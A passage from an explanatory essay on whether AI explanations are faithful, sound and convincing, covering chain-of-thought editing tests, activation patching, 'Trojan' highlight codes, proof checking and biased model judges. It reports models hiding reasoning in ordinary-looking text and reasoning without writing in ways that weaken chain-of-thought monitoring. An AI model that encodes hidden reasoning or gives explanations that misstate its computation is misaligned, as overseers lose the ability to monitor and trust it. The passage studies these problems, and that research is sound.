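To pass, a model had to be consistent both with and without the insertion, and the insertion had to change either its answer or the conclusion of its reasoning. A model that changed course counted as consistent only if it pointed out what was wrong with the earlier step.

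The pass rate ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. It was 24.2% on coding problems and 28.1% on mathematics, compared with 70.2% on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct a mistake in mathematics or code before it can reach an answer, which leads to silent corrections. In a silent correction, the text contains an error that is absent from the answer, and nothing in between explains the change. The model must have made the correction through computation it did not write down.

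The definition may be too strict. Read literally, it means that a model also fails if it spots the inserted error, explains it and returns to its original conclusion, because neither conclusion has changed. Yet we would hope that a model whose answers depend on its reasoning would do this. Most failures came from inconsistency, however, so this strictness probably does not explain many of them.

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) reduced the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B, and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They note that the reinforcement learning mainly rewarded the format and the correct final answer. A model could therefore be rewarded even if its answer did not follow from its reasoning. After adjusting for model and task, accuracy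 had almost no relationship with faithfulness.

Editing the written reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it, but not whether it has the same meaning for the model as for a reader. The model might also never have written the inserted reasoning itself, so its response may be atypical.

### Changing internal activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used a technique called activation patching to test explanations that models wrote after answering. It takes three runs:

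1. Run the model on the original input, and save its activations.
2. Change a few words so that a different answer becomes correct, and run it again.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one word and one layer of the network, put back the saved activation.

Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.9 in the first run, 0.2 in the second and 0.7 in the third. The saved activation has recovered 0.5 of the 0.7 lost in the second run, so it matters a great deal to the answer. Yeo and colleagues repeated this for every word and layer to map which activations mattered to the answer. They made a second map for the explanation and measured how similar the two were. If the explanation draws on quite different activations from the answer, the explanation probably does not describe how the model reached the answer.

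Among Google's Gemma 2 models, those trained to follow instructions did better than those trained only to predict text. On common-sense questions, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 39 out of 100 with instruction training and 18 without. But different tests gave conflicting results. For the 27-billion-parameter model, instruction training raised the patching score slightly, from 34 to 37, but lowered the score from 40 to 15 on a similar test that compares only the importance of the input words.

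Similar maps also do not guarantee that the explanation is true. Suppose the film review model classified the review as negative because of "Iran" and then wrote "The film's subject, Iran, played no part in this rating." Both the answer and the explanation would depend on activations for "Iran", but the explanation would be false. Patching shows where the information came from, but someone still has to check the explanation against that result. Patching also requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

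### Is this faithfulness or self-consistency?

According to Yeo and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that most tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency, not faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. A model is self-consistent if its outputs still fit together after someone alters the input or the explanation. Its answers and explanations could agree with each other even if the explanations misdescribed its computation. Suppose that the hospital's X-ray system ended every explanation with "I also took account of markings in the margin." It would pass a hint test with ward codes whether or not it had used the codes.

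Yeo and colleagues largely accept the objection and turn to internal activations, while Han and colleagues defend behavioural tests on practical grounds. Nobody could read a complete account of the computation, because it would involve every activation, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of faithfulness, so they need a substitute they can measure from the model's text.

I̵n my view the objection is much stronger against a pass than against a failure.

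If adding a hint to the prompt changes a model's answer, the hint is one of the answer's causes, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete, whatever happened inside the model. An explanation that mentions the hint shows much less about faithfulness, because the model can mention it for other reasons, such as a tendency to mention everything in the prompt.

### Trojan explanations

Some systems seem to avoid the problem by design. In a select-predict system, a selector chooses words from the input, and a predictor produces the output from those words alone. The chosen words, called the highlight, are therefore everything the predictor used, and researchers have generally accepted such highlights as faithful.

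In their later paper on highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg show that a highlight can meet this standard and still be useless. Suppose the selector first classifies a film review as positive or negative, then highlights words near the beginning if it is positive and near the end if it is negative. The predictor then classifies the review using only the position of those words, not their meaning. The highlight determines the output, but a reader can't learn from the highlighted words why the review was classified as it was.

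Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, one that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. The code can use features other than position. For example, commas could stand for one answer and full stops for another, or the absence of any informative words could signal an answer.

To find out whether real systems could use such codes, they trained a separate classifier to predict a system's output from only the positions of the highlighted words. They tested three select-predict methods: one by Lei and colleagues (2016), one by Bastings and colleagues (2019), and FRESH, by Jain and colleagues (2020). The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a dash where training failed.

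| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

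In a second experiment, the classifier used only counts of simple features such as commas, dashes and capital letters. For Lei and colleagues' method on IMDB, its accuracy was 57.8% with counts from the highlighted text and 51.2% with counts from the full review.

These results show that the highlights contained information a predictor could have used as a code. They do not prove that any predictor did, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Some of the information may be there for other reasons, for example if people tend to put praise and complaints in different parts of a review. FRESH trains its selector before its predictor, so the two cannot develop a code together, yet its highlights also helped the classifier somewhat.

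A select-predict system can also mislead without a code. The selector might classify the Iran review as negative because it contains "Iran", without using any information about the film's merits. It might then pass on only "disappointed", because it has been trained to select words that lead the predictor to the same answer. The highlight would be the predictor's entire input, but the selector would already have determined the answer from a different word.

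Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation should be faithful in the sense that people will understand it. They propose reversing the select-then-predict order. The predictor first makes a decision from the full text, the selector then highlights evidence for that decision, and the predictor checks that the evidence alone leads to the same answer. Readers who take the highlighted text as evidence for the decision are then interpreting it correctly.

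Chains of thought can have the same problem. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Editing that text could change the answer, as expected if the model relies on it, but a reader would still misunderstand how the model used it.

### Reasoning without writing

A chain of thought is most informative when the model needs it to complete a task, and models can increasingly complete tasks without it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release, partly to see how easily a monitor could catch them doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues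 (2026) find that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of AISI's tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models that AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take up to about 6 minutes.

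The trend will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Developers pursue both for other reasons, so they may unintentionally reduce models' dependence on written reasoning.

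Every line of a chain of thought could be accurate even if the steps that determined the answer are missing, like the sums that the person at the whiteboard in Levy and colleagues' example does in their head. A planted hint would reveal the omission only if the missing steps involved the hint. Editing the chain of thought might show that the answer did not depend on the text, without showing what determined the answer.

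## Justificatory soundness, or whether an explanation gives good evidence

A test of soundness checks an explanation against its subject matter, such as the patient's lungs, the sources for a historical claim or the rules of algebra, rather than against the model, as a test of faithfulness does. Without access to the AI system, a radiologist can use the X-ray and some medical knowledge to judge whether a clouded lower right lung is good evidence of pneumonia.

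### Truth, support and defeaters

An explanation has justificatory soundness if it meets three conditions:

- **Truth:** the grounds it gives are true.
- **Support:** those grounds support the conclusion.
- **No defeaters:** nothing that is known but left out cancels or outweighs the support.

An explanation can fail any one of these and pass the others. The invented branching airways would support a diagnosis of pneumonia if they were in the image, but they are not, so that explanation is false. "The patient is 54 and the image is sharp" may be true, but it does not support the diagnosis. Suppose an X-ray from two years ago shows the same clouded area. The clouding is real, and clouding usually suggests pneumonia, but this patient probably has an old scar. An explanation that mentions only the clouding is then unsound, although everything in it is true.

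The last condition covers only what is known. Otherwise nobody could call a medical explanation sound, because some undiscovered fact might always count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) discusses a similar problem, using an example from Judith Thomson in which turning on your light will badly burn your neighbour, through a coincidence nobody could foresee. Philosophers disagree about whether you therefore ought to leave the light off, or whether only facts you are able to know bear on what you ought to do. If soundness depends on what is known, it can change over time. The clouded-lung explanation may be sound until someone finds the old X-ray.

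Support can be deductive or probabilistic. With deductive support, the conclusion must be true if the grounds are. If every patient on a ward has pneumonia and Mr Okafor is a patient on that ward, then he has pneumonia. New information might show that one of the grounds is false, but it cannot weaken the step from the grounds to the conclusion. With probabilistic support, the grounds only make the conclusion more likely, so the support comes in degrees and new information can remove it. Most explanations outside mathematics and programming give probabilistic support.

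A deductive argument fails if any step it needs is wrong, but a case that rests on several independent pieces of evidence may still hold if one of them is wrong.

### Reasons that favour, motivate or merely explain

Normative reasons favour an action, while motivating reasons are the ones somebody acts on. This distinction helps to separate soundness from faithfulness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. But the Chancellor is corrupt, and her motivating reason is that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

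Some reasons explain an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, since he is thinking about that and not about his own state of mind. But the infidelity never happened, so the fact that he believes it did explains the killing.

Justificatory soundness concerns normative reasons. The entry is about reasons for action, but it notes that an account of them should arguably cover reasons for belief too. Most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts, because only what is the case can favour anything, and this matches the truth condition. Other reasons can outweigh a normative reason, which matches the condition about defeaters. For example, a joke may be funny, which is a reason to tell it, but it may also embarrass someone, which is a stronger reason not to.

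In the X-ray example, the clouded lung is a normative reason to diagnose pneumonia even though the system did not use it, just as lower obesity is a reason for the tax even if the Chancellor never thinks about it. The ward code is closer to a motivating reason, although it is doubtful whether a network acts in the light of anything. The fact that the training data contained many pneumonia patients from that ward would be a merely explanatory reason. It helps to explain the output, but it was not part of the network's input and is not evidence about this patient's lungs.

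Epistemologists similarly distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and believing it for those reasons (Silva and Oliveira, *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*). In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) apply the distinction between normative and motivating reasons to AI, and argue that a model people can justify may deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

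### How strongly a sign supports a diagnosis

In probability theory, how strongly a sign supports a conclusion depends on how much more often the sign appears when the conclusion is true than when it is false. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that 20% of the patients who have a chest X-ray at the hospital have pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia are then 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A clouded area appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. To update the odds after seeing the clouding, multiply them by the ratio of these two rates:

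new odds = old odds × *P*(sign | pneumonia) / *P*(sign | no pneumonia)

The ratio is 8, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 2. Odds of 2 mean two patients with pneumonia for every one without it, which is a probability of 67%.

The ward code appears on the X-rays of 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and the probability from 20% to 43%. At a second hospital, the code is unrelated to illness and appears on 30% of X-rays in both groups. There the ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 20%.

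The same results are easier to see by counting 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have pneumonia.

| Sign | Patients with pneumonia who have it | Other patients who have it | Probability of pneumonia given the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouded area | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Ward code, first hospital | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Ward code, second hospital | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| Clouded area that was already there two years ago | 8 | 32 | 20% |

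The last row shows the effect of a defeater. Long-standing clouding is rare and, in this example, equally common in both groups (4%), so the probability falls from 67% back to 20% once the doctor has seen the old X-ray.

Researchers often call a cue like the ward code "spurious". The calculation shows that a spurious cue can be real evidence in one population and no evidence in another. At the first hospital, the code more than doubles the probability of pneumonia, but only because of how that hospital assigns patients to wards. A reorganisation could make the code useless as evidence. The figures for clouding also vary between populations, since heart failure can cloud the lungs too, but they are likely to be more stable because they depend on what pneumonia does to the body.

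How much support an explanation gives also depends on what the recipient already knows. If the doctor's estimate of 20% was already for patients on this ward, raising it because of the ward code would count the same information twice.

A sign can support a diagnosis without making it probable. At the first hospital, the probability of pneumonia is still below 50% after the doctor sees the ward code. Seeing the clouding instead would raise it to 67%, but whether that is enough depends on the decision. It may justify a course of antibiotics but not an operation. If only 1% of patients had pneumonia, the same clouding would raise the probability to about 7%.

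### Checking steps and grading proofs

Doctors rarely have such exact figures, and many explanations are arguments with several steps rather than single signs. A common way to assess these is to check each step separately. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, did this for 1,002 chains of thought, which three language models had written in answer to general-knowledge questions. Five people assessed each step as follows:

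1. Decide whether the step is relevant to the answer. An irrelevant step does not count against the chain.
2. Decide whether it states a fact, draws an inference or does both.
3. If it states a fact, compare it with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia.
4. If it draws an inference, decide whether it follows from the earlier steps, assuming that the facts in them are true.

In one example, a chain gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from these figures, but the figure for Texas is wrong. The procedure therefore assesses truth and support separately.

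Only 200 of the 1,002 chains passed on every step. In 77.3% of chains, the Wikipedia paragraphs did not fully support at least one factual step, and 18.5% contained a logical error. The 77.3% figure exaggerates how often the models were wrong. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true, but the paragraphs were irrelevant or needed further knowledge to connect them to the claim. The models are also several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

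This procedure does not test for defeaters because it checks only what the chain contains. People applying it to the clouded-lung explanation would approve both the fact and the inference, even with the old X-ray in the patient's file.

Researchers now often use language models to check reasoning steps, so they need to know how good the checkers are. A good checker must find the bad steps without flagging good ones. The *Hard2Verify* benchmark, used in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), has 200 proofs by leading models on 80 competition problems, with every step labelled correct or incorrect. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), one of the checkers, a DeepSeek model, flagged 97.2% of the physics solutions that contained an error, but also 92.2% of those that did not.

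For mathematical proofs, the usual standard is an expert's verdict on the whole argument. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

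(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The true rate could be higher, because the calculation assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and errors that are hard for one judge to see are probably hard for the other too.

Agreement is lower outside pure mathematics. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between two language models. In 79.3% of cases, the two sets of labels agreed on whether a solution contained an error. When both indicated an error, the labels matched on the first wrong step only 51.4% of the time.

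### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A right answer does not guarantee a sound explanation. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

But most of these false steps did no harm. Eight were in lines of thought the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions, about 1% of those with right answers, had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer itself.

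One of the two questions was whether a certain resonance frequency in a model of a violin rises or falls when the player puts a mute on the bridge. The AI model answered that it falls because the *amplitude* falls. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass. A lower amplitude does not imply a lower frequency, so the stated reason does not support the answer. The other question was how many of a system's characteristic values are below 14. The AI model's explanation treated two of them as exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

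Other studies report much higher rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers. Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as a right answer on competition problems. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Jin, Chen and colleagues had nine physicians assess the explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4V gave for 207 diagnostic puzzles based on medical images. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 chains of thought from three small models.

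| Study | Models and task | What counted as a flaw | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models, physics | Any false step | 16% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, mathematics | No valid proof | 8% and almost 30% |
| Jin, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4V, medical images | Error in reading the image, recalling knowledge or reasoning | 35.5% |
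| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, science, arithmetic and general knowledge | Reasoning score below 0.8 | 50–69% |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the models, tasks and standards all differ. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim without a proof as an error, whereas a missing proof can invalidate a mathematical argument. The weakest models have the highest rates, but a model's accuracy is still a poor guide to the soundness of its explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar numbers of right answers on the same problems, but o3 failed to prove its right answers far more often.

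Among GPT-4V's correct answers, 27.2% came with a flawed description of the image, 12.4% with flawed reasoning and 8.9% with flawed medical knowledge. In one case, it correctly diagnosed syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same underlying cause.

Right answers tend to have sounder explanations than wrong ones. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for defects in solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per solution when the answer was right, of which 0.17 were fatal to the argument, and 4.86 when it was wrong, of which 2.31 were fatal. A fatal defect is therefore a good reason to doubt an answer, though some solutions with right answers have one too.

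### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a proof checker can do most of the judge's work. In Lean, a popular proof checker, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules of logic. This check settles whether the proof supports the theorem, and the question of truth then depends only on whether a few axioms are acceptable. Because the support is deductive, no further fact can weaken it.

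Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, that the proof uses no suspicious axioms, and that the software works. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug found by the security company Trail of Bits that shows why. Because of the bug, Lean appears to accept a tiny, meaningless proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The proof uses a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was extremely distant, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text is not empty, a contradiction from which anything can be proved.

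The bug was outside the kernel. Listing the axioms behind the proof in Lean would have revealed an extra one, which lets Lean trust compiled code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a genuine formal proof, written by AI agents, that uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the proof's statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

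A more recent result, on the invariant subspace problem, shows that soundness depends little on how a model reached its conclusion. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation has an eigenvector, a vector that it only rescales. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace, meaning that the transformation maps every point on the line to a point on the same line. The problem is whether every bounded linear transformation on a separable Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, also has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

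On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the answer is no. One of its internal Claude models had found a transformation with no such subspace, and Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed the argument. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports an independent check of the Lean version. The auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three checkers and found that it used only the three standard axioms. They also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, which mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s. When the auditors removed "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof no longer passed.

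None of this evidence depends on how the model found the transformation. The proof would support the theorem equally well whether the model reasoned its way there, tried thousands of constructions or adapted something from its training data, and even if its chain of thought was full of mistakes.

In 2023, Enflo and the mathematician Charles Neville had each released a paper arguing that the answer was yes. Both papers must contain a mistake, since the machine-checked proof contradicts them. A specialist's argument can be unsound even on a problem he knows well, and without a formal version, other people have to find the flaw by reading the argument.

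### Judges who are swayed by plausibility

Few explanations of AI outputs can be checked with a proof checker. Nobody has a formal rule for what counts as a clouded lung, for example, so a person or a model has to judge whether an explanation that mentions one is sound. The main difficulty is that the judge may respond to how convincing the explanation is rather than to whether it is sound.

An argument is more convincing when the judge already accepts its conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues tested this by having seven models check the same physics solutions for reasoning errors while varying the answer presented as "known correct". The instructions included a warning that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning.

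The researchers had models check 82 solutions with wrong answers, sometimes supplying the true answer for comparison and sometimes the solution's own wrong answer. The models flagged errors 66 percentage points less often with the wrong answer than with the true one, and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 177 cases, a model working without an answer had correctly identified the step containing the first error. When the researchers then told it that the solution's wrong answer was correct, it passed the solution in 98 of these cases.

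Conversely, when the researchers supplied a false answer that contradicted a correct solution, the share of these solutions that the models flagged as wrong rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new cases, they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as the error, although the reference labels showed no error there.

Stronger models were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed solutions when it had no answer to compare with, but only 19.2% when told that the solutions' wrong answers were correct. Yeadon and colleagues point out that it is not irrational to find fewer faults in an argument if a reliable source vouches for its conclusion. But a judge who does this is no longer assessing the argument alone, and the source may be wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from the exam that supplied their problems, they found faulty reference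 answers for 16.

Polished presentation can have a similar effect. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a model that tended to overrate proofs with sophisticated frameworks and technical vocabulary. One proof had an elaborate argument about paths but never showed that the paths did not cross, which the argument required. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of ten invalid proofs. The two it missed presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking format. The model rejected all ten when it had to justify each step, though this is a very small test.

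Checking the parts separately also has a risk: a step can look correct even when it depends on an earlier mistake, so a checker needs to track what each step depends on. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that set up a problem about people and cupcakes incorrectly and then applied a valid theorem to it. A model grader awarded marks for using the theorem, even though the faulty set-up had made that step meaningless.

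An unsound argument often looks no different from a sound one. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage. The passage reduced the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the explanations remained coherent. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect proofs and found that only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

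Most of this evidence is about models acting as judges. The evidence about people is less direct but points the same way. The expert judges of mathematical proofs sometimes overlooked errors, and Palta and colleagues' participants lowered their ratings of correct answers after reading arguments against them. In Jin, Chen and colleagues' study, physicians in specialties with higher scores on the puzzles also found more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations of right answers (a rank correlation of 0.917). The study covered only nine specialties, each with different questions, so the correlation may reflect the cases as much as the physicians. But if people who know less do miss more flaws, the people who most need an explanation are the least able to judge whether it is sound.

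Judges can partly protect themselves by separating facts from inferences, consulting the original evidence and forming a view of the argument before they learn the accepted answer. Researchers often skip this last step. The physicians who assessed GPT-4V could see the official answers, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the people who labelled their solutions may have missed subtle errors because they had access to the answers. At the hospital, a radiologist could read the X-ray and the patient's earlier scans before seeing the system's diagnosis or explanation. This would take about as long as working without the system, so the hospital might do it only for a sample of patients.

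## How the three properties come apart

A radiologist who reads the X-ray before seeing the explanation can judge whether the explanation is sound, but still does not know whether the system used the evidence the explanation cites or whether other doctors would believe it. An explanation can have or lack each of the three properties, and a version of the X-ray example fits each of the eight combinations.

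Each row of the table describes a different patient and a different system. "Texture 212" is an invented measure of fine detail in the lung. Suppose that it is usually high in patients with pneumonia and rarely high in others, but that no doctor has heard of it.

| Convincing? | Faithful? | Sound? | What the system used | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Clouded area | "The lower right lung is clouded." |
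| Yes | Yes | No | Clouded area, which the patient's file shows to be an old scar | "The lower right lung is clouded." |
| Yes | No | Yes | Ward code | "The lower right lung is clouded." |
| Yes | No | No | Ward code | "Branching airways stand out in the upper left lung." (They do not.) |
| No | Yes | Yes | Texture 212 | "Texture 212 is high in the lower right lung." |
| No | Yes | No | Ward code, at a hospital where it is unrelated to illness | "The margin carries the code of ward 6." |
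| No | No | Yes | Ward code | "Texture 212 is high in the lower right lung." |
| No | No | No | Ward code | "The image is 1,024 pixels wide." |

The sentence about the clouded lung appears in three rows, and a reader cannot tell from its wording which row applies. To find out, they would need the patient's file and a test of the system.

### The surprising combinations

An explanation can be faithful and convincing but unsound. In the case of the old scar, the system did respond to the clouding, and a doctor who has not opened the file would accept it as a reason. The explanation accurately describes the system's faulty reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong.

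A faithful explanation of a model can be a poor account of the phenomenon it predicts, even if the model makes no mistakes. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that predict a phenomenon perfectly, only one of which has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. A scientist with a faithful explanation of her model cannot tell which of the two she has, because neither the accuracy of the predictions nor the faithfulness of the explanation depends on how the phenomenon works. For example, if the ward code in a hospital predicted pneumonia perfectly, a faithful explanation of a system that read only the code would be a poor account of pneumonia.

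According to the paper, if the scientist considered only models whose structure might be realistic, her knowledge of the structure would come from that assumption, not from the model or its explanation.

When Anthropic's model Claude explains how it added two numbers, its explanation can be sound and convincing but unfaithful. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one path through the network that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. To add 47 and 38 this way, one path would put the answer somewhere in the eighties and the other would find that it ends in 5. But when someone asks Claude how it did the sum, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. That method is valid and anyone can check it, but the network did not use it. Levy and colleagues make the same point about longer reasoning, which may be a valid proof without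 being the computation that produced the answer.

*CheXthought* (2026) looked for this combination in chest X-ray systems by blacking out the part of the image that showed a finding and counting how often each of four models still reported the finding. A model that does so cannot be relying on that part of the image. The project's own model had the lowest rate, 4%. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a black patch is conspicuous, and a model could learn to report nothing there while still relying on other cues when the image is intact.

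The texture 212 example shows that an explanation can be faithful and sound but unconvincing. A doctor has no reason to trust an unfamiliar number and might reasonably ignore it. If the hospital showed the doctor how well the measure had worked in 1,000 earlier patients, the explanation would become more convincing but no more faithful or sound.

Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts, and suggest that language models could translate them into plain language. They also warn that the translation may leave things out or invent causes. A language model that turned "texture 212" into "fluid in the lung" would make the explanation more convincing but less faithful.

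### Having good reasons and believing for them

Epistemologists have long studied a similar distinction. A person has *propositional justification* for a claim if they have good reasons to believe it, whether or not they believe it. They have *doxastic justification* if they believe it and properly base their belief on those reasons.

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* illustrates this with two jurors who have heard the same strong evidence that a defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit bases her belief in his guilt on the evidence, while Miss Not believes he is guilty because he looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification, but only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification.

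The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. An explanation of why a system said "pneumonia" makes a claim about a link of this kind, and a faithfulness test checks that claim. A soundness test is closer to a test of propositional justification, which means having good reasons for a belief, whether or not one holds it for those reasons. Soundness, however, does not depend on who has the reasons. The parallel is loose because a network may not have beliefs.

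In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a case that challenges the link, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. The evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven of eight murders, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer is superstitious, and he comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent of that murder. He sees that the argument is good, but he wants so strongly to believe that one person committed all eight murders that the argument alone could not change his mind, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief.

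Lehrer thinks the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. If so, a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it. Goldman (1979), in *What is Justified Belief?*, finds this unconvincing. When he clearly imagines the lawyer believing only because of the cards, it seems wrong to him to say that the lawyer knows, or justifiably believes, that the client is innocent.

The two philosophers disagree about the lawyer, but the argument is good on either view. If he presented it in court, it would support the client's innocence equally well wherever his own belief came from. But if he gave it as his reason for believing the client innocent, it would be unfaithful in the sense used for AI systems, because his belief came from the cards.

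Some philosophers hold that a person's belief is based on a reason if the person believes the reason is a good one. Applied to AI, this view would make faithfulness too easy to achieve, because a language model that had relied on the ward code could still agree that clouding is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia.

### Good reasons, badly used

Turri mainly argues against the common view that a belief is doxastically justified whenever it is propositionally justified and based on what justifies it. In his counterexample, two jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, both know that Mansour had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several witnesses saw him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. Miss Proper reasons that these facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely. Miss Improper also concludes from them that he is guilty, but only because a tea-leaf reading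 led her to think that they make it overwhelmingly likely. Her belief is unjustified even though she bases it on good evidence.

Turri's other case avoids the possible objection that the two jurors reason from different evidence, since Miss Improper has an extra reason, the tea leaves. Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. From these two premises alone, each man concludes that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses the ordinary rule that "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" together give "*q*". Lacy uses a rule by which any two statements give any third, so he could just as easily have concluded that the Spurs will lose.

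The case does not depend on which theory of basing is right, because Turri stipulates that the premises caused both men's beliefs and that both men consider them an excellent reason for believing as they do. Only Ponens's belief is justified, because only he used the premises competently. Turri compares this to carpentry, where good tools and timber do not guarantee a well-built deck.

An AI explanation can give true and sufficient reasons that the system really used, without showing that the system used them badly. Suppose two systems diagnose pneumonia from the clouded area of a chest X-ray. One has learned to recognise the kind of clouding that pneumonia causes. The other responds to any large bright patch, including a pacemaker. Both give the explanation "The lower right lung is clouded."

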